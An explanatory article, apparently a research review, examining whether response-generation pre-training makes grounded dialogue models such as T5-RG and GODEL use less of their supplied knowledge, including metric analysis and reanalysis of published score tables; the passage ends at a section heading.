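# Why response-generation pre-training can make dialogue models ignore the knowledge they are given

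## Grounded dialogue and how the use of knowledge is measured

A dialogue model reads the earlier turns of a conversation, called the dialogue history, and produces the next turn. A grounded dialogue model also reads a set of facts that its reply should use, called the grounding knowledge. This could be an encyclopedia passage, a list of hotel details, or a few sentences about the character the model is playing. A chatbot that looks up a web page before it answers works this way.

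Designers give dialogue models facts because replies generated without them tend to be bland or wrong about details. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes a test conversation about *Star Trek* in which the person's next turn mentions six feature films. DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, produced "I think it's worth it."

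A dialogue model may not use the facts it is given in its reply. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2022) reported in *KPT* that extra training on ordinary conversations, with no facts in the input, made a model worse at two of four grounded tasks. They suggested that this training teaches a model to answer from the conversation and ignore the facts. Judging that suggestion requires knowing what the four tasks involve and what their scores measure.

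### Two objectives

Training usually has two stages. Pre-training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by having it predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on examples of a specific task. Few-shot fine-tuning uses only a small number of examples (50, 100 or 200 dialogues in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues).

The pre-trained model in those experiments is T5, which takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. For grounded dialogue, the input is a single string containing a short instruction, the knowledge and the dialogue history, in that order, and the output is the reply. Hotel details, graph relations and encyclopedia passages must all be written as text in that string.

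Dialogue training itself comes in two versions, which aim at different probabilities:

Response generation: P(reply | history)

Grounded generation: P(reply | history, knowledge)

The upright bar reads "given". In both versions the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is a product over its tokens, and training lowers the negative logarithm of that product:

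loss = −Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, input)

Here wᵢ is the i-th token of the human reply. The input is either the history alone or the history and the knowledge, and the rest of the formula is the same in both cases. Response-generation pre-training means training the model on many conversations with only the history as input, before any fine-tuning with the knowledge included.

Zhu and colleagues exclude the search for relevant facts from the problem. A rule, a database query or a retrieval system supplies the facts before the model generates a reply. If the reply lacks them, the model is at fault, not the search.

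### Four tasks, and how much of the knowledge belongs in the reply

All four test datasets consist of conversations that crowd workers typed for the purpose. In two of them, MultiWOZ and OpenDialKG, the reply has to express everything the model receives.

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) collected 10,438 conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre, on topics such as hotels, restaurants and trains. Annotators labelled the turns with dialogue acts. An act pairs an intent, such as "inform" or "recommend", with slots (attributes such as price range or phone number) and their values. Zhu and colleagues use the acts for the clerk's next turn as the grounding knowledge. In their example, the tourist wants a cheap guesthouse, the acts contain a count of 9 matching places and the name Autumn House, and the clerk replies, "Oh, yes, there are 9. I do recommend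 the Autumn House." The reply must include both values. The conversation history matters so little here that Zhu and colleagues cut it to the latest three turns.

OpenDialKG (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. The graph comes from Freebase, a public database, and holds about 1.19 million triples. Pairs of workers talked about films, books, sport or music. On each turn, one worker saw a list of relevant facts, picked from it, and used the choice in a message. In the test, the model receives the triple that the human picked, so it doesn't have to select one. In one example, the triple connects the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* to Science Fiction through the relation "has_genre". The user likes the book and wants a recommendation, and the human reply asks whether they like it because it is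 science fiction. *Neural Path Hunter* (2021) notes that workers could also chat without using the facts, and *Generative Subgraph Retrieval for Knowledge Graph-Grounded Dialog Generation* (2024) reports that 49% of turns have a triple.

In PersonaChat and Wizard of Wikipedia, the model must choose which of the given facts to use, and it should often leave most of them out. For PersonaChat, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, gave each of two workers a persona of about five short sentences and asked the pair to get to know each other. The model receives the whole persona as input at every turn. Suppose the persona includes a cat and a job as a kindergarten teacher, and the partner has just mentioned a dog named Max. The human reply then mentions the cat but not the job. An opening such as "Hello! How are you today?" needs none of the persona.

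For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired a worker who could read passages retrieved from Wikipedia (the wizard) with one who could not (the apprentice). The wizard clicked on the one sentence that best suited the next message, out of about 61 candidates, or on "no sentence used", which wizards chose 6.2% of the time. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the text. Zhu and colleagues instead put a passage of a few sentences into the input and leave the model to find what is usable in it.

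The input string also marks the difference between the tasks. The label "grounded knowledge" comes before MultiWOZ acts and OpenDialKG triples, and "all knowledge" comes before personas and passages.

### Knowledge utility

Zhu and colleagues compare each generated reply with the human one, using standard measures of word overlap such as BLEU. They also compute "knowledge utility", which is meant to capture how much the model uses the supplied facts. Its formula depends on the dataset.

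For MultiWOZ it is one minus the slot error rate (SER):

knowledge utility = 1 − SER, where SER = (p + q) / N

*Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) defines the slot error rate as (p + q)/N, where N is the number of slots in the dialogue act, p is the number missing from the reply and q is the number of redundant ones. The guesthouse turn has N = 2. A reply that says only "There are 9" misses one slot and scores 0.5. A reply with both values plus a phone number that was not in the acts also scores 0.5, so an omission and an invention raise the score equally. The slots are counted by exact matching, which doesn't work for yes-or-no slots such as whether a hotel accepts dogs. Still, *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) compared automatic slot error counts with blind manual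 annotation and found that they tracked the accuracy of individual systems very closely. A high slot error rate on MultiWOZ is therefore decent evidence that details are missing or superfluous.

The OpenDialKG score is an F1 over entities. F1 combines precision, the share of what the model produced that is right, with recall, the share of what was wanted that it produced:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

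The F1 score counts only the head and tail entities of the supplied triples. Precision is the share of those entities in the generated reply that also occur in the human reply, and recall is the share of those in the human reply that also occur in the generated one. Zhu and colleagues compute micro F1, which pools the counts over all turns. In the example, the human reply contains one of the two candidate entities, Science Fiction. A generated reply of "Yes, it is classic science fiction" would score 1, and so would "No, that book is not science fiction", because the score does not measure the relation between the entities. Adding a wrong author would not lower the score either, because the author is not in the triple.

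For PersonaChat and Wizard of Wikipedia the score is an F1 over words, after the removal of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "in"). If the knowledge has k remaining words, the reply has r, and they share s, then precision is s/r, recall is s/k, and the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2s / (r + k)

This metric compares the model's reply with the supplied knowledge. *Understanding and adding metrics*, from the documentation for the dialogue research toolkit ParlAI, uses "F1" for overlap with the human reply, so the two scores are easy to confuse.

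In tasks that involve selection, k covers the entire persona or passage even when only one sentence of it is relevant. A reply of seven content words, all taken from a passage of 60, scores just 14/67, or about 0.21. Scores on these two datasets are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same data. The formula also gives no credit for paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues had workers rewrite the personas to reduce word overlap, and "Horses are my favorite animal" became "I am into equestrian sports". A reply based on the second sentence would make good use of the first but have an F1 of zero.

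### A false reply that outscores a true one

Zhu and colleagues illustrate Wizard of Wikipedia with the knowledge sentence "Radiohead are an English rock band from Abingdon, Oxfordshire, formed in 1985." Removing the stop words *are*, *an*, *from* and *in* leaves eight words: *Radiohead, English, rock, band, Abingdon, Oxfordshire, formed, 1985*.

The other speaker has just heard a Radiohead song, and the human reply is "I love Radiohead! It's hard to believe that they've been together since 1985!" Removing the stop words leaves *love, Radiohead, hard, believe, together* and *1985*. Two of those six words occur in the knowledge, so F1 = 4/14, or 0.29.

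An invented near-copy gives the wrong year: "Radiohead are an English rock band from Abingdon, formed in 1995." Seven content words remain (*Radiohead, English, rock, band, Abingdon, formed, 1995*), and six of them match. The false reply's F1 is therefore 12/15, or 0.80, almost three times the true reply's score.

The choice of stop words does not cause this result. A version of ParlAI's scoring code hosted by Hugging Face removes only punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*. Under that rule, the human reply scores 0.15 and the near-copy 0.86, a worse result.

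Two further replies help to pull apart the properties that a single score runs together.

| Reply | Word-overlap F1 | Supported by the knowledge? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love Radiohead! It's hard to believe that they've been together since 1985!" | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
| "Radiohead are an English rock band from Abingdon, formed in 1995." | 0.80 | No | No |
| "Radiohead released OK Computer in 1997." | 0.15 | No | Yes |
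| "That's great! Which song was it?" | 0 | Makes no factual claim | Makes no factual claim |

Knowledge utility, shown in the column of numbers, measures how much of the supplied material appears in the reply. A reply is faithful if the grounding knowledge supports what it asserts. The near-copy is unfaithful because one digit differs from the passage. A reply is true if it agrees with the world, and it can be true or faithful without being both. The sentence about *OK Computer* is true, but the model must have got it from its weights, since the passage does not mention the album. If the passage had given 1995, the near-copy would be faithful but still false, and its F1 would rise to 0.93.

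The bland question in the last row matters most for the claim about pre-training. A model that ignores the knowledge it is given and makes small talk scores zero on knowledge utility, even though it asserts nothing unsupported. A lower score on Wizard of Wikipedia or PersonaChat could therefore mean that the model invents more, makes more small talk, or paraphrases more. A lower score on MultiWOZ is less ambiguous, because a reply that omits the name of the guesthouse fails at the task even if everything in it is correct. Zhu and colleagues' human evaluation does not resolve the ambiguity for the other datasets, because the judges compared replies for coherence with the conversation and for knowledge utility, but were not asked separately whether the replies were true.

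Measurements on real systems show the same gaps. Dinan and colleagues estimated how much knowledge each speaker showed by computing the word overlap between the speaker's turns and the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia page. On topics that also occurred in the training data, their best generative model scored 30.0 out of 100 and human speakers scored 11.1. Yet conversation partners rated the humans 4.13 out of 5 on average and the model 2.92. These ratings measure how much people liked the conversation, not whether the replies were true, but they show that more overlap does not necessarily make a reply better.

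*Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?* (Zhao, Wu and Xu, 2020) directly tested whether the knowledge in replies was correct. Four annotators judged replies to 500 Wizard of Wikipedia contexts on familiar topics, marking whether each reply contained any knowledge and whether that knowledge was correct. Replies from a fine-tuned GPT-2 that worked without the passages contained knowledge in 77.4% of judgments and correct knowledge in 47.6%. For a system that read the passages, the figures were 67.8% and 50.4%. GPT-2 offered facts more often, but only about 61% of its knowledge-bearing replies were correct, compared with about 74% for the system with passages. Many of the errors were in details such as numbers, times and places; one reply said that Elvis Presley moved to Nashville at the age of 14 in 1926, nine years before he was born.

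## The same model with and without response-generation pre-training

Zhu and colleagues compared T5, as its developers released it, with T5-RG, the same model after response-generation pre-training. They fine-tuned both versions in the same way on the four grounded tasks, so any gap between their scores comes from the extra training or from chance.

Zhu and colleagues propose a different kind of pre-training, which places keywords from the conversation in the input. T5-RG is one of their baselines, so its comparison with T5 is a by-product. They discuss the gap between the two models in three sentences, and most of the evidence is in their tables of scores.

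### How they trained and tested the two models

The pre-training data for T5-RG came from eight public datasets containing 2.5 million dialogues. These yield 11.4 million training samples, each with a dialogue history and the turn that follows it. Reddit threads supply 5.2 million of the samples. Another 4.7 million come from WikiDialog, an artificial dataset in which a model wrote the questions and the answers are text from Wikipedia. T5-RG learned to produce only the answers from this dataset. The remaining 1.5 million samples are mostly goal-oriented conversations, such as bookings, with a little small talk.

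In many of these turns, T5-RG had to predict details that were not in the dialogue history. For example, a clerk names a restaurant that no earlier turn mentions, or an answer in WikiDialog gives a date from an article that is not in the input.

Zhu and colleagues trained two sizes of the model, T5-small with 60 million weights and T5-base with 220 million, for one pass through the data (one epoch). Eight graphics processors handled 64 samples each at a time, so the pass took about 22,000 weight updates.

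For fine-tuning, they drew 50, 100 or 200 dialogues at random from a task's training set and the same number from its validation set. They stopped training once the loss on the validation dialogues had not improved for five epochs, and kept the version with the lowest loss. They repeated the draw five times for each setting to see how much the results depended on which dialogues were drawn. At test time the models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so generating the replies involved no randomness.

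The five draws vary only the fine-tuning data. The paper does not report repeating the response-generation pre-training, so the standard deviations do not include variation between pre-training runs.

### Knowledge utility in 24 comparisons

Four tasks, two sizes and three amounts of data give 24 comparisons. The table shows mean knowledge utility over the five draws, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

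| Dataset | Size | Model | 50 dialogues | 100 dialogues | 200 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | base | T5 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 82.0 ± 3.8 | 88.2 ± 5.2 |
| | | T5-RG | 64.2 ± 8.3 | 75.0 ± 3.5 | 81.9 ± 8.2 |
| | small | T5 | 77.1 ± 9.6 | 83.3 ± 5.1 | 88.9 ± 2.8 |
| | | T5-RG | 67.2 ± 4.2 | 76.6 ± 5.0 | 82.5 ± 3.1 |
| OpenDialKG | base | T5 | 54.6 ± 23.9 | 57.2 ± 7.8 | 52.9 ± 4.4 |
| | | T5-RG | 52.6 ± 2.8 | 60.8 ± 3.7 | 65.1 ± 6.2 |
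| | small | T5 | 46.7 ± 14.3 | 58.0 ± 9.4 | 61.5 ± 4.5 |
| | | T5-RG | 47.1 ± 2.8 | 57.8 ± 4.2 | 63.5 ± 3.1 |
| PersonaChat | base | T5 | 11.9 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 6.8 | 17.5 ± 3.5 |
| | | T5-RG | 14.2 ± 1.3 | 13.9 ± 3.5 | 18.1 ± 2.4 |
| | small | T5 | 15.1 ± 4.2 | 17.1 ± 1.3 | 17.4 ± 3.5 |
| | | T5-RG | 13.9 ± 4.2 | 14.6 ± 3.3 | 16.5 ± 1.6 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | base | T5 | 17.1 ± 3.3 | 7.7 ± 2.7 | 9.7 ± 3.9 |
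| | | T5-RG | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 8.1 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 1.7 |
| | small | T5 | 13.7 ± 4.7 | 11.0 ± 1.1 | 10.5 ± 1.7 |
| | | T5-RG | 7.1 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 9.6 ± 0.8 |

T5-RG is lower in 15 of the 24 comparisons. Some of those gaps are tiny, and many are small next to the standard deviations. A rough check is to divide each gap by its standard error:

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 5)

s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations, and 5 is the number of draws. For T5-base on MultiWOZ at 100 dialogues, the standard error is √((3.8² + 3.5²)/5), or 2.3, and the gap of 7.0 is about three times that. With five draws per model, a gap must exceed roughly 2.3 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

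Seven of the 24 gaps pass, compared with about one expected by chance. Five of the seven favour plain T5: MultiWOZ for T5-base at 100 dialogues and T5-small at 200, and Wizard of Wikipedia for both model sizes at 50 and T5-small at 100. The other two, both with T5-base, favour T5-RG: OpenDialKG at 200 dialogues and PersonaChat at 50. So the extra training changed how much knowledge appeared in the replies, but the direction depended on the task.

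### A steady loss on MultiWOZ

The difference is clearest on MultiWOZ, where T5-RG scores lower than T5 at both sizes and with every amount of data. With response-generation pre-training, T5-base falls from 82.0 to 75.0 at 100 dialogues and from 88.2 to 81.9 at 200, and T5-small falls from 77.1 to 67.2 at 50. The gap is negligible only for T5-base at 50 dialogues.

Because the score is one minus the slot error rate, a fall from 88.2 to 81.9 means errors rise from 11.8 to 18.1 per 100 slots, or by about half. The gap barely narrows between 100 and 200 dialogues. At both model sizes, T5-RG needed 200 dialogues to score about as well as T5 did with 100.

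T5-RG was pre-trained on about 1.4 million samples of goal-oriented conversation, the same genre as MultiWOZ, but this evidently did not help it state the right hotel details.

Still, T5-RG cannot be ignoring the dialogue acts altogether. The acts supply names, phone numbers and counts, such as the nine guesthouses in the earlier example, which the history seldom contains. A model that ignored the acts could not get near 80% of the slots right. T5-RG has become less complete or less accurate in turning the acts into a sentence.

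It is unclear which of those the model lost, because Zhu and colleagues do not publish separate counts of missing and redundant slots. Omitting the guesthouse's name would fit the idea that the model ignores the knowledge it is given. Adding a phone number that nobody supplied would be a different fault, perhaps learned from the booking conversations.

### A loss on Wizard of Wikipedia that fades with more data

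The biggest drop in the table is on Wizard of Wikipedia, where response-generation pre-training lowers T5-base's score from 17.1 to 5.1 at 50 dialogues. If a passage has 60 content words and a reply has ten, those scores correspond to about six and two shared words, respectively. At 100 dialogues, the two models score about the same, with T5-RG at 8.1 and T5 at 7.7.

T5-RG drew level with plain T5 mostly because plain T5 got worse. Its score more than halved when it was trained on twice as many dialogues. The 17.1 is also the highest score of any model this size on the dataset, including the models that Zhu and colleagues designed for the purpose. They do not comment on the reversal. Plain T5's word overlap with the human wizards' replies fell too, from 12.0 to 8.9. It should have risen if the model had merely switched from copying the passage to talking more like the wizards, which would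 have been harmless. Fine-tuning T5-base on 100 dialogues seems to have gone badly.

The trend is smoother for T5-small. As the data grow, plain T5 falls from 13.7 to 10.5 and T5-RG rises from 7.1 to 9.6, so the gap shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.9. At both model sizes, T5-RG uses much less of the passage than T5 after 50 dialogues, but almost as much or slightly more after 200.

T5-RG's score may be as low as 5.1 because of its pre-training data. The model might have learned to make small talk from Reddit, or learned from WikiDialog to state facts stored in its weights. Its replies might also be shorter, which lowers the score when the passage is long, but the paper doesn't report reply lengths.

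On PersonaChat, T5-RG scores higher than the same model without the extra training in all three comparisons for T5-base, and lower in all three for T5-small. None of the gaps exceeds 2.5 points, and only the one for T5-base at 50 dialogues passes the rough test. These scores are not evidence that the extra training consistently changed how the models used personas.

### OpenDialKG and the published summary

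Zhu and colleagues write that T5-RG is worse than T5 on MultiWOZ and OpenDialKG, but their tables support this only for MultiWOZ. On OpenDialKG, T5-RG has the higher knowledge utility in four of six comparisons, including 65.1 against 52.9 for T5-base at 200 dialogues.

The two comparisons in which T5 beats T5-RG are weak evidence. For T5-small at 100 dialogues, the difference is only 0.2 points. For T5-base at 50 dialogues, T5 leads by 2.0 points, but its standard deviation is 23.9, compared with 2.8 for T5-RG. With that much spread, the best and worst of T5's five scores must be more than 43 points apart, so its mean of 54.6 does not represent a typical run.

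The results on the other measures are similar. T5-RG has higher BLEU and higher word overlap with the human reply in five of the six comparisons on OpenDialKG. In all six, it has higher ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of words in the same order as in the human reply.

This does not establish that response-generation pre-training helps with knowledge graphs. Plain T5-base scored lower with 200 dialogues than with 100. With 200, it also scored lower than T5-small, which is about a quarter of its size. As on Wizard of Wikipedia, plain T5-base appears to have fine-tuned poorly, which may explain some of T5-RG's 12-point lead. At the small size, plain T5 improves with more data, as expected, and it and T5-RG score within about two points of each other throughout.

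The extra training did make results steadier. T5-RG has a smaller standard deviation in 16 of the 24 comparisons, a larger one in six and an equal one in two. Someone with only one set of 50 dialogues might reasonably care about steadiness as much as about the mean.

The results support a narrower claim than the published one. Of the two tasks that require the model to state all the knowledge it is given, the model repeatedly does worse with response-generation pre-training on one, and does the same or better on the other.

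### Closer to the human reply, with less of the knowledge

Zhu and colleagues also report unigram F1, which measures the overlap in content words between the model's reply and the human reply. T5-RG has a higher F1 than T5 in 16 of the 24 comparisons, but lower knowledge utility in 15. In seven comparisons, its replies contain less of the knowledge but overlap more with the human reply.

| Setting | Overlap with the human reply, T5 → T5-RG | Knowledge utility, T5 → T5-RG |
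|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, small, 50 dialogues | 4.0 → 7.2 | 15.1 → 13.9 |
| PersonaChat, small, 100 dialogues | 4.5 → 7.3 | 17.1 → 14.6 |
| PersonaChat, small, 200 dialogues | 5.6 → 7.5 | 17.4 → 16.5 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, small, 100 dialogues | 9.0 → 10.0 | 11.0 → 8.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, small, 200 dialogues | 8.6 → 10.6 | 10.5 → 9.6 |
| MultiWOZ, base, 50 dialogues | 35.0 → 36.2 | 65.9 → 64.2 |
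| OpenDialKG, small, 100 dialogues | 25.6 → 26.1 | 58.0 → 57.8 |

The differences in the last two rows are well within the noise. The first five rows come from tasks in which a good reply often leaves out most of the knowledge. On PersonaChat, the gain in overlap at 50 dialogues is several times its standard error, while the drop in knowledge utility is less than half its standard error. This suggests that T5-small was inserting bits of persona where the human speaker had not, and that T5-RG did so slightly less and chatted more appropriately. Someone grading those replies would probably not conclude that T5-RG had ignored its persona.

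The most interesting row is Wizard of Wikipedia at 100 dialogues, where both changes are large relative to the spread. T5-RG used less of the passage, but its responses were closer to the wizard's own messages. This is an improvement if T5-RG dropped irrelevant sentences that T5 was copying, but not if it replaced a fact from the passage with a pleasantry that happened to share words with the human reply.

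This charitable reading does not hold for MultiWOZ, where the reply has to contain the details. With 100 or 200 dialogues, T5-RG scores lower than T5 on both measures at both model sizes. For T5-base with 200 dialogues, response-generation pre-training lowers overlap with the human reply from 50.3 to 47.8, and knowledge utility also drops.

### The explanation, and evidence near it

Zhu and colleagues contend that response-generation pre-training "teaches the model to generate the response based on the context", meaning the dialogue history, and that the model therefore "tends to ignore the (heterogeneous) grounding knowledge". "Heterogeneous" refers to the variety of forms that the knowledge takes, from dialogue acts to encyclopedia passages. They ran no experiment to test this explanation separately from the scores that prompted it.

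*Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022) had made a similar suggestion nine months earlier. It includes a new version of BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that can search the web. The original had learned from dialogue tasks, and the new version's pre-training combined those with ordinary language modelling, in which a model continues a text of any kind. Human judges found that the new version used knowledge more but was less engaging. The paper suggests that language modelling "emphasizes using the context more than dialogue tasks do", where "context" means the text in the input. This independent result points the same way, but the architecture had also changed slightly, so the new training mixture may not account for the whole difference.

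*ConvLab-3* (Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author, provides some evidence against a rival explanation, that any further training on this sort of text would have damaged T5. The team pre-trained a T5 model on four of the same eight datasets, all goal-oriented, but to turn dialogue acts into replies, so the model had the relevant facts in its input throughout. After fine-tuning on 1% of MultiWOZ, about 100 dialogues, its slot error rate was 9.8, compared with 19.0 for a T5 without the pre-training.

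That 19.0 corresponds to a knowledge utility of 81.0, very close to plain T5's score at 100 dialogues in the comparison with T5-RG. Training on booking conversations with the acts supplied halved the errors from nearly the same starting point, while training on a much larger mixture without the acts increased them by more than a third. The mixtures differ too much for this to be a controlled test. But in the T5-RG experiment, the models trained on the same eight datasets with keywords in the input also avoided the loss on MultiWOZ. The loss seems to come from the absence of anything like knowledge in the input, rather than from the conversations.

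Pre-training on conversations without knowledge can help in some cases. In *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2020), a model pre-trained on ungrounded dialogues and separate documents, then trained on an eighth of the grounded data, matched a model trained on all of the grounded data when tested on unfamiliar topics. That second model had no pre-training, whereas T5-RG is compared with a T5 that has already learned from a huge collection of general text. Further pre-training on conversations can make such a model worse.

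### What the design leaves untested

One can test whether a model ignores the knowledge it is given by changing that knowledge and checking whether the reply changes. Zhu and colleagues did not replace or remove passages at test time, and they had no cases in which the supplied text contradicted what the model had stored in its weights. Knowledge utility does not measure reliance directly, since a reply could share words with the passage only because the dialogue history had already mentioned them.

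The human evaluation compared the keyword-trained model with T5-RG and with GODEL, another dialogue model based on T5. It did not include plain T5, so judges never made the comparison between T5 and T5-RG that could have settled some of this.

The experiment did not score faithfulness either. The nearest evidence concerns a different pair of models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, which is GPT-2 after further training on Reddit conversations. *FaithDial* (2022) had workers edit the wizard's replies in Wizard of Wikipedia conversations so that the knowledge supported them. It then fine-tuned both models on complete datasets and checked their replies with a classifier that flags unsupported statements. The classifier flagged 60.1% of GPT-2's replies and 59.4% of DialoGPT's after fine-tuning on the original Wizard of Wikipedia, and 5.8% and 5.6% after fine-tuning on the edited conversations. The Reddit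 training changed the rate by less than one percentage point in both cases, far less than editing the replies did.

A second measure in *FaithDial* is less favorable to DialoGPT. It generates questions from a reply and compares the answers found in the reply with those found in the knowledge. After training on the original conversations and then the edited ones, GPT-2 scored 73.4 and DialoGPT scored 65.6, although DialoGPT was ahead by about a point after training on the original conversations alone. The paper does not give the sizes of the two models, so they may not be matched as exactly as T5 and T5-RG are. Together, the results are compatible with some harm to faithfulness but do not show it consistently.

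All the T5-RG results also come from small samples, and the gap could close with more data, as it did on Wizard of Wikipedia. In *ConvLab-3*, the benefit of pre-training with dialogue acts shrank to 1.4 points of slot error with 10% of MultiWOZ, and with the whole training set BLEU was 35.8 with or without this pre-training. The harm from response-generation pre-training may also disappear with that much data.

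Two studies with full training sets compared BlenderBot, which learned from conversations, with BART and T5, which learned from general text. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021) gave each model the sentences a human had picked from web pages. The overlap between its replies and those sentences was 22.8 for a BlenderBot with 400 million weights and 23.1 for a BART of the same size. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) instead supplied passages from a search of Wikipedia, and the corresponding scores were 23.7 for BlenderBot, 22.5 for BART and 25.9 for a larger T5. These models differ in more than their training data, so the comparison could hide a modest penalty from conversational training, but it would be unlikely to hide one as large as T5-base showed on Wizard of Wikipedia after 50 dialogues.

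## GODEL and the addition of knowledge to pre-training

In June 2022, six months before Zhu and colleagues published their results, Peng, Galley and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) reported a similar comparison in *GODEL*, with one more training stage. They trained T5 on Reddit conversations and then on dialogues and questions that came with the relevant facts. T5 got worse at grounded tasks after the Reddit stage, but after the grounded stage it did much better than the original T5.

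### DialoGPT, a model trained on replies alone

The Reddit conversations came from an earlier Microsoft project, *DialoGPT* (2019). Zhang, Sun and colleagues collected 147 million exchanges from comment chains posted between 2005 and 2017, and trained GPT-2 to predict each reply from the dialogue history alone. Zhu and colleagues describe T5-RG as a T5 version of DialoGPT.

A dialogue model can score well on similarity to human replies without seeing the knowledge it is supposed to use, even on a benchmark designed around that knowledge. The DSTC7 competition asked systems to reply to Reddit threads using information from outside the conversation. DialoGPT received no such information, yet its 345-million-weight version scored 2.31 on BLEU, which measures this similarity, against 1.83 for the competition's winner. With beam search, which compares several candidate replies as it writes, it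 scored 6.05, while replies by real people scored 3.13. The researchers supposed that the model had learned background information in pre-training and was "unhindered by the lack of a grounding document".

### Three stages of training

GODEL stands for Grounded Open Dialogue Language Model. Its first stage is ordinary training on web text, which Peng and colleagues took over from existing models: T5 for the two smaller versions, with 220 million and 770 million weights, and GPT-3 for the largest, with 175 billion. The next stage uses DialoGPT's 147 million Reddit dialogues. The last adds knowledge to the input, from four sources:

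- DSTC7 supplies two million Reddit exchanges with outside text.
- MS MARCO contains questions and passages that the Bing search engine found. The model receives the passages that annotators had marked as the basis of the answer.
- UnifiedQA puts many question-answering datasets into one text format, with a passage for each question.
- Schema-Guided Dialog has about 20,000 task-oriented conversations. The knowledge here is the belief state, a running record of what the user wants.

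T5-RG also learned from Schema-Guided Dialog, but without the belief states.

For the main tests, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 50 dialogues per task. Two of the tasks are Wizard of Wikipedia and Wizard of the Internet, a similar dataset based on web searches. In both, the model receives only the sentences that the human wizard used (the gold sentences), so it doesn't have to select the relevant ones. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. In MultiWOZ, it receives the belief state and the database status, and has to choose what to tell the user. This is harder than the version in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the dialogue acts already specify the content of the reply.

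### What each stage did to T5

The ablation, a test that adds the stages one at a time, used the 220-million-weight model. The scores combine all four tasks.

| Training before the 50 dialogues | BLEU | F1 against the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Web text (plain T5) | 9.13 | 34.75 |
| Web text and Reddit dialogues | 8.00 | 31.92 |
| Web text, Reddit dialogues and grounded data (GODEL) | 12.77 | 42.80 |

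Three other measures of similarity to the human reply change in the same direction. Peng and colleagues conclude that dialogue pre-training alone "hurts performance", probably because the model "primarily learns to be conversational", while all four tasks require it to use supplied knowledge.

This strengthens the T5-RG result, because a different team, using a different collection of conversations and partly different tasks, also found that T5 became worse at grounded dialogue after response-generation pre-training. The agreement also makes it less likely that T5-RG's losses came from something peculiar to its mixture of eight datasets, such as the artificial WikiDialog answers.

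But the two experiments measured different things. T5-RG's replies were often closer to the human ones but used less of the knowledge. In the GODEL ablation, the Reddit stage made the model's replies less similar to the human ones, and the published scores do not include knowledge use at that stage. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference. When a model receives the exact sentence the human used, or has to answer a question from a passage, a reply that ignores the text will usually also differ from the human one. DialoGPT's success on DSTC7 is a reason not to rely too heavily on that connection.

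The drop is also small for an experiment of this kind. Peng and colleagues report that the gain from the grounded stage is statistically significant, but they report no significance test for the loss from the Reddit stage, and they do not report repeating the draw of 50 dialogues. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, T5-base's scores on MultiWOZ varied considerably between draws of 50 dialogues, so a loss of 2.8 points of F1 on a single draw would not be convincing by itself.

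### Why the grounded stage helped

The recovery from 31.92 to 42.80 is much larger than the loss, but it has more than one possible cause. The grounded stage changed the form of the input and also added millions of new examples, some of them close to the test tasks. Peng and colleagues did not run the cleaner experiment of training one model on the grounded data and another on the same data with the knowledge deleted.

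The results for individual tasks suggest that the resemblance mattered. GODEL's F1 was higher than plain T5-base's by 2.4 points on Wizard of Wikipedia, 1.9 on Wizard of the Internet and 7.4 on CoQA. The gain over all four tasks was 8.1, so if this is an average, MultiWOZ must have gained more than 8.1, because the other three gained less. MultiWOZ is the task most like Schema-Guided Dialog, which has the same kind of belief states, and CoQA is the one most like the question-answering data. On MultiWOZ, the success rate, which measures whether the system supplies all the details the user asked for, rose from 22.5 with T5-base to 46.1 with GODEL.

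Plain T5-base may also have fine-tuned badly on MultiWOZ, as it seems to have done on other tasks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. T5-large had a success rate of 56.2, and the corresponding GODEL reached 62.1. Over all four tasks, the larger model gained only 1.4 points of F1, from 44.47 to 45.82. There is no Reddit-only version at that size, so it is unclear whether the loss from dialogue training also shrinks in larger models.

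The ablation also lacks a model that went straight from web text to grounded data. A related project with several of the same researchers, *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with a Unified Knowledge Representation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), trained T5-large that way. The team started with 894,000 turns from Reddit threads linked to Wikipedia pages, looked for matching facts in a knowledge graph, and discarded every turn whose reply did not resemble any of the facts closely enough, which left only 321,000. So even in threads about a specific document, most replies would have done little to teach a model to use it.

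On Wizard of Wikipedia, human judges rated how knowledgeable the replies were from 0 to 2. Without any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' model scored 1.25 and plain T5 scored 0.98. After fine-tuning on 50 dialogues, they scored 1.39 and 1.31. Grounded pre-training can evidently help without a Reddit stage before it, though the advantage was already slight after 50 dialogues.

### Use of the gold sentence

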